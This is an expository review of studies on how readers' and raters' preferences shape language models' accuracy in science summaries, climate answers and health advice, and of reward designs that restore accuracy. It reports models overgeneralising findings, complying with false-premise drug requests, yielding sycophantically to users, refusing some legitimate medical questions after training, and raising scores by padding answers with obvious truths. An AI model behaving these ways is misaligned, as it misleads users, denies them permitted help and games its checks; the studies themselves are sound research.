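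Broadly worded findings do harm only if readers interpret them broadly. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, with 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each participant read 18 one-sentence findings, some generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), some in the past tense, and some hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to engage with it further. The researchers also put the questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 separate chats each.

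| Rating of generic claims, compared with laypeople | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

So a biomedical researcher may mean something narrower by a generic sentence than her readers understand. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended rewriting such sentences in the past tense, but this may help less than hoped, because laypeople still took past-tense findings to apply much more widely than the two groups of specialists did.

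Across all groups, participants rated past-tense findings slightly more credible than generic ones (by 0.05) and hedged findings less credible (by 0.14), so a writer who wanted to be believed would have a reason to drop hedges but not to change "was" to "is". Generic claims, however, made people slightly more inclined to read on or share the finding, by 0.05 to 0.07 points. These differences are all small, and participants saw the sentences without any surrounding text.

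### Rival explanations for the broad summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training may be partly responsible. Raters might mark down answers that hedge or are very precise, which would teach models to write confident sentences that seem to apply to everyone. The study did not test this explanation.

Even a mild preference among raters for broad wording could make a model draw broad conclusions much more often. Suppose that before preference training, 20% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had broad conclusions, matching the medical abstracts. To reach 65%, training would have to multiply the odds of a broad conclusion by about 7.4. With β at 0.5, raters would have to pick the broader of two summaries 73% of the time, but with β at 0.1, they would have to pick it only 55% of the time.

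The 2026 study gives some reason to doubt that people have this preference, at least when they think about wording. Participants chose the best way to report a significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Of those who expressed a view, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", which several people called overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version in 52% of its chats, and its answers often described it as direct and easy for non-experts to use. A developer who uses AI graders could therefore be rewarding broad claims that most people would reject if asked directly. Human raters comparing whole answers in a hurry might also reward the unqualified version without noticing.

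The wording most people preferred is also a problem for the earlier study's measure, because it appears among Peters and Chin-Yee's examples of overgeneralisation. In one example, Llama 3.3 wrote in a summary that a study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing blood clots after joint replacement.

Models may instead have picked up broad claims from the texts they learned to predict, before any rater was involved. The abstracts themselves offer plenty of examples. Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 from medical journals and 100 from journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, and their totals imply a large difference between the two sets:

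| Texts with a broad conclusion | 100 medical abstracts | 100 other abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| originals | 20 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | 83 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | 86 |

Nearly all the broadening by these four older models happened in medicine. Leading medical journals commonly report results in the past tense, while the other journals evidently allow much broader statements. A model would produce this pattern if it wrote about every field in roughly the ordinary style of science writing. Outside medicine, almost nine in ten abstracts already contained a broad conclusion, which also left little room for an increase.

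In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters objected to the explanation that chatbots exaggerate because the articles they summarise do, noting that summaries often contained broad claims when the articles did not. This shows that the models weren't merely copying, but they could still have learned to make such claims from the millions of other texts they were trained on.

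The odds of a broad conclusion also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature 0, where a model always takes the most probable next word, the odds were 76% lower than at 0.7. Suppose a model gives "was" a probability of 60% and "is" a probability of 40%. It writes "is" about 36% of the time at temperature 0.7 and never at 0. If "is" were the more probable word, the model would always write it at temperature 0. The narrow wording therefore seems to have been the more probable one more often than not in the models tested at temperature 0. Preference training could still have made the broad wording more common, but it can't have made it the usual first choice in those models.

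The comparison between older and newer models doesn't settle the question either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generally overgeneralised more. ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, but they noted that it was still a "research preview" and took this to fit the idea that further tuning for helpfulness makes the problem worse. However, a preview label is weak evidence of how much preference training a model has had. With the simple prompt, DeepSeek also produced slightly fewer broad conclusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. And Anthropic has used preference training for Claude since the early versions, so it evidently doesn't always produce summaries like Llama 3.3's.

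### Readers' ratings of revised scientific prose

Readers seem to like scientific prose that models have revised. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) took passages from 2022 papers on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. They had GPT-3.5 improve each passage using one of ten prompts that their colleagues and students had used, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of passages, with two people judging each pair.

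| Quality | Average preference for the revised text (−2 to +2) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| clarity | 0.44 | < 0.001 |
| excitement | 0.25 | < 0.001 |
| authenticity | 0.12 | 0.019 |
| trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.054 |

The preference for clarity is unsurprising, since some of the prompts asked for readable or coherent text. Trustworthiness ratings leaned the same way, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and some raters clearly favoured the human originals while others favoured the revisions.

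Miletić and Falk found that GPT-3.5 often removed references when it improved a text, but they didn't check whether the revisions changed the meaning. Removing references leaves readers of a clear, lively passage with less to check it against, yet the revised passages scored no worse for trustworthiness. This doesn't show that readers were misled, because a passage can lose a citation and remain correct.

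Five of the raters gave interviews afterwards and were generally negative about AI writing, although the ratings as a whole favoured the revised texts. Miletić and Falk speculate that the revisions' frequent use of vivid verbs such as "enhance" and "highlight" may come from human feedback or from exposure to polished writing. Their experiment compares people with one finished model, so it can't separate these two explanations.

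### Climate answers in 2023

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 300 questions, each answered in three or four sentences. A third of the questions came from popular Google searches, a third from a list of climate myths and a third from Wikipedia articles. Three raters with a relevant education scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, four for presentation and four for knowledge.

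The models, tested in autumn 2023, scored markedly higher for presentation than for knowledge. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT ranked first on three of the four presentational dimensions but fourth or lower on knowledge. Bulian and colleagues thought RLHF probably explained the fluent writing, but they did not test this.

They also gave GPT-4 a description of the criteria to see whether it would write better answers:

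| Dimension | Basic prompt | Prompt with the criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| style | 4.33 | 4.10 | −0.23 |
| clarity | 4.34 | 4.24 | −0.10 |
| linguistic correctness | 4.43 | 4.29 | −0.14 |
| tone | 3.34 | 3.59 | +0.25 |
| accuracy | 3.77 | 3.92 | +0.15 |
| specificity | 3.29 | 3.46 | +0.17 |
| completeness | 2.72 | 2.97 | +0.25 |
| treatment of uncertainty | 2.73 | 2.92 | +0.19 |

All four knowledge scores rose, while every presentational score except tone fell. Bulian and colleagues see a trade-off between knowledge and presentation, but the changes are modest. The fall in linguistic correctness is also odd, because GPT-4's spelling and grammar probably didn't get worse. Raters may have found the new answers harder to read and marked them down on related qualities as well.

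On average, presentation fell by 0.055 points and knowledge rose by 0.19. A rater would therefore prefer the new answers to the old ones if she gave knowledge more than about 22% of the weight. Few people would say they give it less than that, but a rater who doesn't notice the gain in accuracy can't take it into account.

Bulian and colleagues tried to help raters notice such differences by showing them critiques while they scored. GPT-4 wrote a critique of the answer for each dimension, and for the knowledge dimensions it supported its objections with quotations from Wikipedia. The researchers tested this method on 30 examples they had written, each containing a known problem. A majority of the three raters caught 77% of the problems with the critiques and 60% without them. Even without critiques, raters who had used them in earlier studies found more issues than raters who had never seen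 any, which suggests that people learn what to look for.

This test counts only real problems. A critique can also convince raters that a sound answer contains an error, and Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that the assistance may influence raters in ways beyond helping them find faults. They did see some sign of independent judgment, since raters who found a critique unhelpful gave the answer higher scores. Measuring how much critiques mislead raters would require a matching set of correct answers paired with mistaken critiques.

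### Climate answers since 2025

Knowledge of climate science is no longer such an obvious weakness in language models. *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google DeepMind and several universities, uses questions that people had put to a climate chatbot. The models tested included GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Huebscher and colleagues say the models' grasp of the science was often at PhD level. But the models were weak on evidence, hallucinating between 10% and 25% of their references.

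An invented reference can persuade readers when an invented fact alone might not, because it suggests that someone else has checked the claim. But the test encouraged models to invent references, since the prompt required a web address for every piece of evidence and the models had no search tool. They had to supply addresses from memory or disobey the prompt. The figures are therefore weak evidence about chatbots that look up their sources.

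The human ratings in this study show most directly how a preference for an answer can differ from a judgment of its content. Forty climate researchers, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, helped produce "hybrid" answers, which people edited with the help of a weaker Gemini model. Members of the group then compared these with the leading models' answers. A panel of six senior academics, all co-authors of the paper, judged 72 of the comparisons again. The scores below are Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess.

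| Answers from | Researchers, overall | Researchers, knowledge | Researchers, images | Senior panel, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1115 | 1067 | 862 | 1149 |
| people with a weaker Gemini | 1015 | 831 | 1486 | 910 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1015 | 970 | 1042 | 943 |
| o3 | 950 | 1078 | 716 | 959 |
| GPT-5 | 906 | 975 | 633 | 1040 |

The researchers rated o3 highest for knowledge and the hybrid answers lowest, yet preferred the hybrid answers overall. On the usual Elo scale, o3 would win about 81% of comparisons with the hybrid answers on knowledge but lose about 59% overall. Images seem to explain much of this preference, and a good chart can be a sound reason to prefer an answer. Huebscher and colleagues also suspect that the researchers had grown used to Gemini's style, and found GPT-5 terse and heavy with mathematical notation.

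The senior panel ranked GPT-5 second and the hybrid answers last, and treated images as less important. Its ratings are uncertain by more than 100 points in either direction, and the 72 comparisons came from cases where the researchers had disagreed with an AI judge, so they aren't typical. Still, even though the researchers were experts, a reward model trained on their choices would have learned to favour illustrated answers in a familiar style over answers they considered more knowledgeable.

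Rubrics can also introduce overstatement. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking criteria for each question, and the senior academics found that some drafts reflected an overconfidence in the published literature, where positive findings are overrepresented. They corrected the drafts by hand. A developer who used such drafts uncorrected as a training reward would reward models for repeating the exaggeration.

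Other climate tests remove presentation. *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) asks for the average July temperature at a given latitude and longitude, so the answer is a single number that can be compared with the record. This makes accuracy easy to measure but leaves out the explanations, caveats and references that most people want from a climate answer.

### Comparing a model before and after preference training

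All of these studies compare finished models with one another or with people. Such comparisons can show which chatbot stays closer to an abstract. They can also provide counterexamples, such as Claude 2, to the claim that every model trained on preferences broadens findings. But finished models differ in size, in the text they learned from and in every later stage of training, so the comparisons can't show which of these differences caused a gap between Llama 3.3 and Claude.

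*ClimateChat* (2025) makes a closer comparison, but of a different kind of training. It compares a model trained on climate questions and answers with a related model that was not trained on them, and finds that the first answers climate questions better. The same approach would work for preference training if developers released the version of a model from just before that stage. That version should already be able to follow instructions, so that it can write a summary when asked.

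Both versions of the model would summarise the same abstracts with the same prompt, temperature and word limit. Coders who didn't know which version wrote each summary would record whether it omitted time limits, doses or comparison groups, or changed the tense. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in broad conclusions from 20% to 30%, the study would need about 290 abstracts, or somewhat fewer because both versions summarise the same ones.

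A rise would not show that raters' preferences had caused it. To test that, the researchers would also have to give the reward model pairs of summaries that differ only in scope, such as "dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks" and "dulaglutide controls blood sugar". They would then have to show the same pairs to raters, both with and without the abstract. If raters chose the broad version only when they couldn't see the abstract, developers could fix the problem simply by showing it to them. If raters chose the broad version either way, developers would have to change what they ask raters to judge.

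## Health information

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that more than 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT for health questions by early 2026. Many of them probably believe what they read. In the survey reported in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on each of several subjects, including health.

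Several studies have measured how readers judge health answers, and others have tested whether finished models go along with users' medical mistakes.

### What made COVID-19 explanations persuasive

Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, collected 1,498 false claims from 2020 and articles in which professional fact-checkers had debunked them. They had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, write articles about the same claims. Ninety-nine Americans each compared five pairs of articles without knowing that AI was involved. In each pair, a person had written one article and a model the other.

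Of the 495 judgments, 306 (61.8%) rated the model's article more persuasive, 29.1% favoured the human one and the rest were neutral. The results for clarity and for including the necessary information were almost identical, at about 62% each, so readers may have based all three ratings on one overall impression.

Readers liked the models' articles because the articles started with the main point, left out side issues and sounded neutral and professional. They described some of the human articles as scattered, "angry" or "accusatory". So text can be persuasive without being rhetorical in the usual sense. If a developer penalised emotional appeals and boasts, models could still write in most of the ways these readers liked, and they could present a false claim just as neatly and calmly as a true one.

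The models' articles also scored lower on measures drawn from theories of health communication, including certainty and three persuasive strategies: appeals to credibility, evidence and impact. Software rather than experts scored the articles. For certainty and the persuasive strategies, each article received the score of its highest-scoring paragraph. This favours longer articles, and the human articles averaged 765 words against the models' 335. The readers, however, saw only pairs of similar length.

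Within those pairs, differences in certainty and in the three strategies didn't significantly predict which article readers found more persuasive. Appeals to authority were the only text feature tested that did, and readers preferred models' articles that used fewer of them.

Zhou and colleagues asked which article was more persuasive, but didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed or check the articles' facts. With the better of two prompts, the models identified about 94% of the claims as false, so a few of the models' articles may have supported a false claim. The researchers suspect that references to reputable sources made the articles seem more professional, even when the references were wrong or invented.

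### Accurate and inaccurate medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether laypeople notice bad medical advice. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged 56% of GPT-3's answers to be of high accuracy and 44% to be of low accuracy. In one of three experiments, 96 laypeople rated a mix of answers without knowing who had written them.

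| Laypeople's ratings | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors'. But the doctors' replies were short, some were hard to follow, and readers found GPT-3 easier to understand. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but that this wasn't guaranteed, a hedge that can make an uninformed answer sound careful.

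"Low accuracy" is also a loose category. An answer fell into it if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe".

By a rough calculation from the 0.2 gap in trust and the spread of the ratings, one reader's rating of an accurate answer would be higher than another's rating of an inaccurate one about 56% of the time. In the worked example with four kinds of answer, accuracy fell unless accurate answers won at least 59% of comparisons with inaccurate answers in the same style. The example's other numbers are invented, so this doesn't predict the effect of training on such ratings, but it shows that readers can favour accuracy, as these did, and still favour it too weakly to stop training from reducing it.

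Other studies found readers better at spotting errors. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as heartburn and chest pain. Participants judged accurate advice to be accurate 75% of the time, and inaccurate advice to be accurate 23% of the time. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by two points on a seven-point scale, while whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative made little difference.

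The result may differ from Shekar and colleagues' because the errors were of a different kind. Denecke and Gabarron had asked an AI system to write inaccurate advice about familiar problems, whereas GPT-3's errors were unintended, and deliberate mistakes may be easier to spot. The later study also had only five inaccurate conversations, which the researchers labelled without a clinician's check, and it didn't vary tone independently of accuracy.

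*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger tests, with random assignment, on 338 students and 563 online workers. Each participant saw a hospital's discharge instructions beside a GPT-4o version that was either accurate or contained errors the researchers had planted in three places. Participants trusted the accurate versions more in both experiments. Among online workers who relied on AI to an average degree, the difference was only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, even though the original text was on the screen.

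In both experiments, the difference shrank by 0.4 to 0.5 points for each extra point on a scale of habitual reliance on AI. Putting key passages in bold didn't help. Reliance wasn't randomly assigned, so heavy users may differ in other ways. But they presumably give a large share of a product's thumbs-up ratings, so user feedback would be a weaker check on accuracy than a survey of the general public suggests.

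### Requests built on a false premise

Models can also supply false medical information on request. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models from 2023 and 2024 requests that made no sense, such as explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The two are the same drug, and earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly.

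GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most, at 21. When the prompt told the models that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 requests and correctly explained why. So both models had learned the relevant facts but didn't use them by default, much like the chatbot in the simulated shop.

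Training on 300 examples of justified refusals helped too. Of 100 requests about cancer drugs that it should have refused, GPT-4o mini rejected 12 before the training and all 100 after it. But it also turned down 5 of 20 legitimate requests, and Llama 3 8B turned down 8 of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models explained their refusals, though patients whose sensible questions go unanswered may disagree.

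Chen and colleagues argue that training models to be helpful, including through RLHF, teaches them to write whatever a user asks for. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they had no versions of the models from before that training. Models could also learn this from worked examples of following instructions, without any preference training.

Newer models still yield to pressure in some medical conversations. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) cites experiments from 2026 in which many models gave in the first time a user pushed back. In another experiment it cites, invented sources made models more sycophantic when included with the question, but less so when the model had already answered. Greater capability may help only partly. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) describes a finding that larger models resist better, although models that reason before answering may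 rationalise the user's false belief.

### Emotional support

Agreement is harder to judge when a user describes a quarrel than when they describe a drug. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers measured how much each reply soothed the user, offered another way of seeing the situation, or endorsed the user's account of what happened and who was to blame.

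Both the friend role and the therapist role made the replies more soothing. But compared with replies given without a role, the friend's replies endorsed the user's account more (by 0.21 standard deviations), and the therapist's endorsed it less (by 0.10).

Two raters with clinical training then coded 60 replies, and 94 laypeople rated those 60 plus 30 others. By majority vote, the laypeople noticed only 18 of the 30 endorsements that both trained raters marked. They also rated the three versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 out of 4 for the friend role, 2.78 for the therapist role and 2.73 for no role.

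Training on ratings like these would do little to encourage endorsement and nothing to restrain it. The similar averages don't quite rule out a preference, though. The 90% confidence interval for the friend's lead over the therapist in helpfulness ran from −0.08 to 0.27, and strong optimisation can amplify a small lead. The roles also differed only modestly in how much they endorsed the user's account. A more direct test would have compared the ratings of individual replies that did and didn't endorse it.

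None of the laypeople had written the posts, so no reply sided with them in a dispute of their own. Endorsement is also not always a mistake, since some users have been treated badly. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately on what counted as endorsement (0.40, compared with 0.80 for soothing, where 1 is perfect agreement).

A chatbot can also cause harm without saying anything false. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of a patient who fears catching HIV from a door handle. A chatbot might list improbable routes of infection even-handedly and add some reassurance. Each sentence could be accurate, but the reply would still treat the fear as reasonable, a view that therapy tries to undo. This is a clinical argument that is not backed by trial data.

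### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers against physicians' rubrics. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum available.

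An invented rubric for the vitamin C question shows how the points work:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A (accurate) | Answer B (cheerful, false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| states that daily vitamin C doesn't prevent colds in most people | +8 | met | not met |
| mentions that colds may be slightly shorter | +3 | met | not met |
| uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| promises that vitamin C will prevent colds | −7 | not met | met |

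Answer A scores 13 out of 13. Answer B scores −5 out of 13, however much a reader might enjoy it.

How much accuracy, communication or hedging counts therefore depends on the criteria and points for each conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. About 30% of the 41,180 criteria it applied described content to avoid. The paper counted hedging as part of accuracy where the evidence is uncertain, so a confident overstatement can lose points even if its basic claim is right.

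Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two physicians, who said "met" 77% of the time overall. If two people each said "met" at random 77% of the time, they would disagree in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed moderately more often than chance would predict. In a sample of 3,000 graded examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement).

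Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation left out relevant details or was ambiguous. They disagreed in only 13% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, the same rate as for questions with no uncertainty.

Current models still lose many points on a harder version, HealthBench Professional, which uses 525 queries from clinicians. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested 22 models on it, and reports these scores out of 100 for the ten that ranked highest across its five benchmarks:

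| Kind of task | Median of the ten models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| patient communication | 69.1 | 82.0 |
| medical understanding | 60.5 | 63.7 |
| evidence-based medicine | 58.7 | 62.4 |
| clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| safety and ethics | 48.8 | 62.5 |
| medical calculation | 47.0 | 56.3 |

All ten models scored highest on patient communication. Each row covers different questions with different criteria, and the calculation questions may be harder, so the scores don't show that the models have learned to talk better than they reason. The scores are adjusted for length because automated grading can give longer answers an advantage. The InclusionMed team left the original HealthBench out of its overall index because it no longer separated models well enough.

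### Caution and liability

Physicians can detect errors that laypeople miss, but they also have a professional reason to be cautious, because missing an emergency can end a career. Suppose an unnecessary trip to hospital does a patient 1 unit of harm and a missed emergency does 500. Advising the trip is then worthwhile if the chance of an emergency is above about 0.2%. A physician who also fears a lawsuit might count a missed emergency as 2,000, which lowers her threshold to 0.05%. If the real chance is 0.1%, her criteria would reward an answer that sends the patient to hospital, although the patient would be better off at home. A model trained on such criteria could learn to exaggerate danger.

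The HealthBench paper lists risk tolerance among the reasons physicians disagree. Physicians' verdicts on emergency referrals also split more often than average, in 25.8% of cases. This suggests that some physicians are more cautious than others, but not that physicians as a group are too cautious.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in individual physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. This suggests that unusually lenient or harsh graders had little effect on the results, but the figure doesn't measure any bias that all the physicians shared. Such a bias could also explain why they agreed on questions without a settled answer. They may know how much hedging the evidence calls for, or they may have learned the same defensive phrases in medical training.

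Knowing that an answer comes from AI can bias physicians as well. In Shekar and colleagues' study, three physicians who knew the source rated GPT-3's answers as less accurate than the doctors'. Six others who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Because the groups contained different people, part of the gap may come from how strict each physician was. Hiding the source easily prevents this bias, but it wouldn't change how cautious a physician is.

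These studies didn't measure the effect of liability. HealthBench drew on physicians from many countries, so its developers could compare criteria from places where patients often sue with criteria from places where they rarely do. Records of what happened to patients with the same symptoms would be a better standard, since they would show how often urgent care was necessary.

### From readers' ratings to training

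Zhou, Shekar, Ahmed and their respective colleagues studied readers, while Chen and colleagues tested models that were already trained. None of these teams trained a model on readers' ratings of health answers and then checked whether its advice became less accurate.

A closer link comes from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reports that training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, cites this paper. Connecting the finding to preference training would require evidence that people who rate health answers reward warmth. The readers in Zhou and colleagues' study praised a calm, unemotional tone, but they were reading fact-checks, and people who are ill may want something different.

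An experiment could test whether preference training makes medical advice more persuasive and less accurate. Laypeople and physicians would choose between the same pairs of health answers, and researchers would train one copy of a model on each group's choices. Clinicians would then check answers from the original model and both copies against the evidence, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and laypeople would say which advice they would follow. If the copy trained on laypeople's choices gave worse advice than the original model and more people were willing to follow it, that would be direct evidence of the effect.

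## Whether changing the ratings or the reward restores accuracy

Outside medicine, researchers have already changed the ratings or the reward and measured the effect on accuracy. If changing only one part of the process improves accuracy, then that part affects accuracy. But preference training didn't necessarily cause the original errors, because a better reward can also correct mistakes that a model learned from its pretraining text.

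### Rewarding checked facts

One approach keeps preference training but replaces the raters with a fact-checker. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had small Llama models write several biographies of the same person, or several answers about the same medical condition. GPT-3.5 split each response into separate claims, and another model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The researchers then paired the responses and used DPO to train the models to prefer the one in each pair with the larger share of supported claims.

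| Version of Llama 2 7B | Correct claims, biographies | Correct claims, medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| trained to imitate sample answers | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version, trained with RLHF | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| DPO on checked facts | 89.5% | 78.3% |

Preference training can therefore make a model more accurate if the preferences favor factually correct answers. But Meta's RLHF version was no less accurate than the version trained only on sample answers, so the table shows no loss of accuracy from RLHF that DPO could reverse. Meta's version also wasn't trained specifically on biographies or medical questions. When Tian and colleagues gave it the same DPO training, its accuracy rose to 83.1% on biographies and 68.2% on medical answers.

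A second version of the method turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times and gave the claim a higher score if the answers agreed, without using Wikipedia. This raised accuracy on biographies to 84.6%. Since the score contained no outside facts, much of the improvement must have come from leaving out claims that models were unsure of. The biographies also had fewer correct claims, about 11 each compared with 17 in the Wikipedia version.

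Both versions made the writing less conversational, and some biographies no longer told events in order. The gains also may not carry over to other subjects. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained a model on preferences about biographies and found that nearly every training method did poorly on other kinds of question. DPO also makes the whole chosen answer more likely, including any false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by learning only from the correct sentences in chosen answers and the incorrect ones in rejected answers.

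Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tested the effect of the reward more directly by training copies of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with three different rewards. The first was an AI judge's rating of overall quality. The second was the share of the answer's claims that web pages supported. The third was 1 if an AI checker found nothing in the answer that contradicted the retrieved pages, and 0 otherwise.

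| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Comparisons won on general requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| AI judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| all or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The last column shows how an AI judge rated the models' answers against those of a fixed reference model. Training on the quality rating made long answers slightly less accurate, but both rewards for checked facts made them much more accurate. The choice of reward therefore had a large effect on accuracy, at least when an AI judge stands in for raters.

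The reward based on the share of true claims made answers less useful because a model can raise its score without removing any errors. An answer with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80%, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 90%. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the answer scores 0 until both false claims are gone.

The all-or-nothing reward also gives full marks to "I don't know". On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 and right answers from about 20 to 18. Biographies shrank from 30 claims to about 14, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. So the model mostly left out claims it would have gotten wrong, though someone who wants a best guess may find it less helpful.

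This reward led to very short, uninformative answers when the drift penalty was too weak. Raising the penalty's weight, β, from 0.001 to 0.003 prevented this. The check looks only for contradictions, so the reward does not penalize invented details that none of the retrieved pages mention.

A team at Meta tried to keep answers useful by rewarding more than accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used the reward

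F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the starting model's, otherwise 0)

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that a web search supports. The first term measures accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third is an AI judge's verdict on relevance and general quality. Adding 1 to T keeps the model from scoring well with a single safe fact: one true claim out of one scores 0.5, while 30 out of 40 score 0.73.

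| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Comparisons won against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| accuracy and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Without the quality term, the model drifted off the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model from an early run said he was an immigration lawyer and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long and accurate account of immigration law. Adding the quality term lowered accuracy by less than two points and led the judge to prefer the answers to the starting model's.

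That term reintroduces a preference judgment, this time from an AI system. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines a factual checklist with a preference reward model and a length penalty. Checked facts can therefore supplement preferences more easily than they can replace them, because people also want answers that are readable and address their question. A rubric can also combine the two, as HealthBench's physician-written criteria do.

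Checking answers for accuracy takes a lot of computing power or money. Chen and colleagues at Meta cut the time needed to verify an answer from two minutes to under five seconds, but used 32 powerful graphics processors to do it. They did not have people check the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. Tian and colleagues had people count errors and found that the share of correct claims in biographies by a Llama 1 model rose from 58% to 85%.

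### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward for correct answers can still encourage bluffing. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns 0, a model should always guess, and it loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, after each answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

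reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. Its average reward depends on the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 |
| 40% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.07 |
| 95% | −0.14 |

The model gets the highest average reward by reporting its confidence honestly. If its chance of being right is p and it reports q, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

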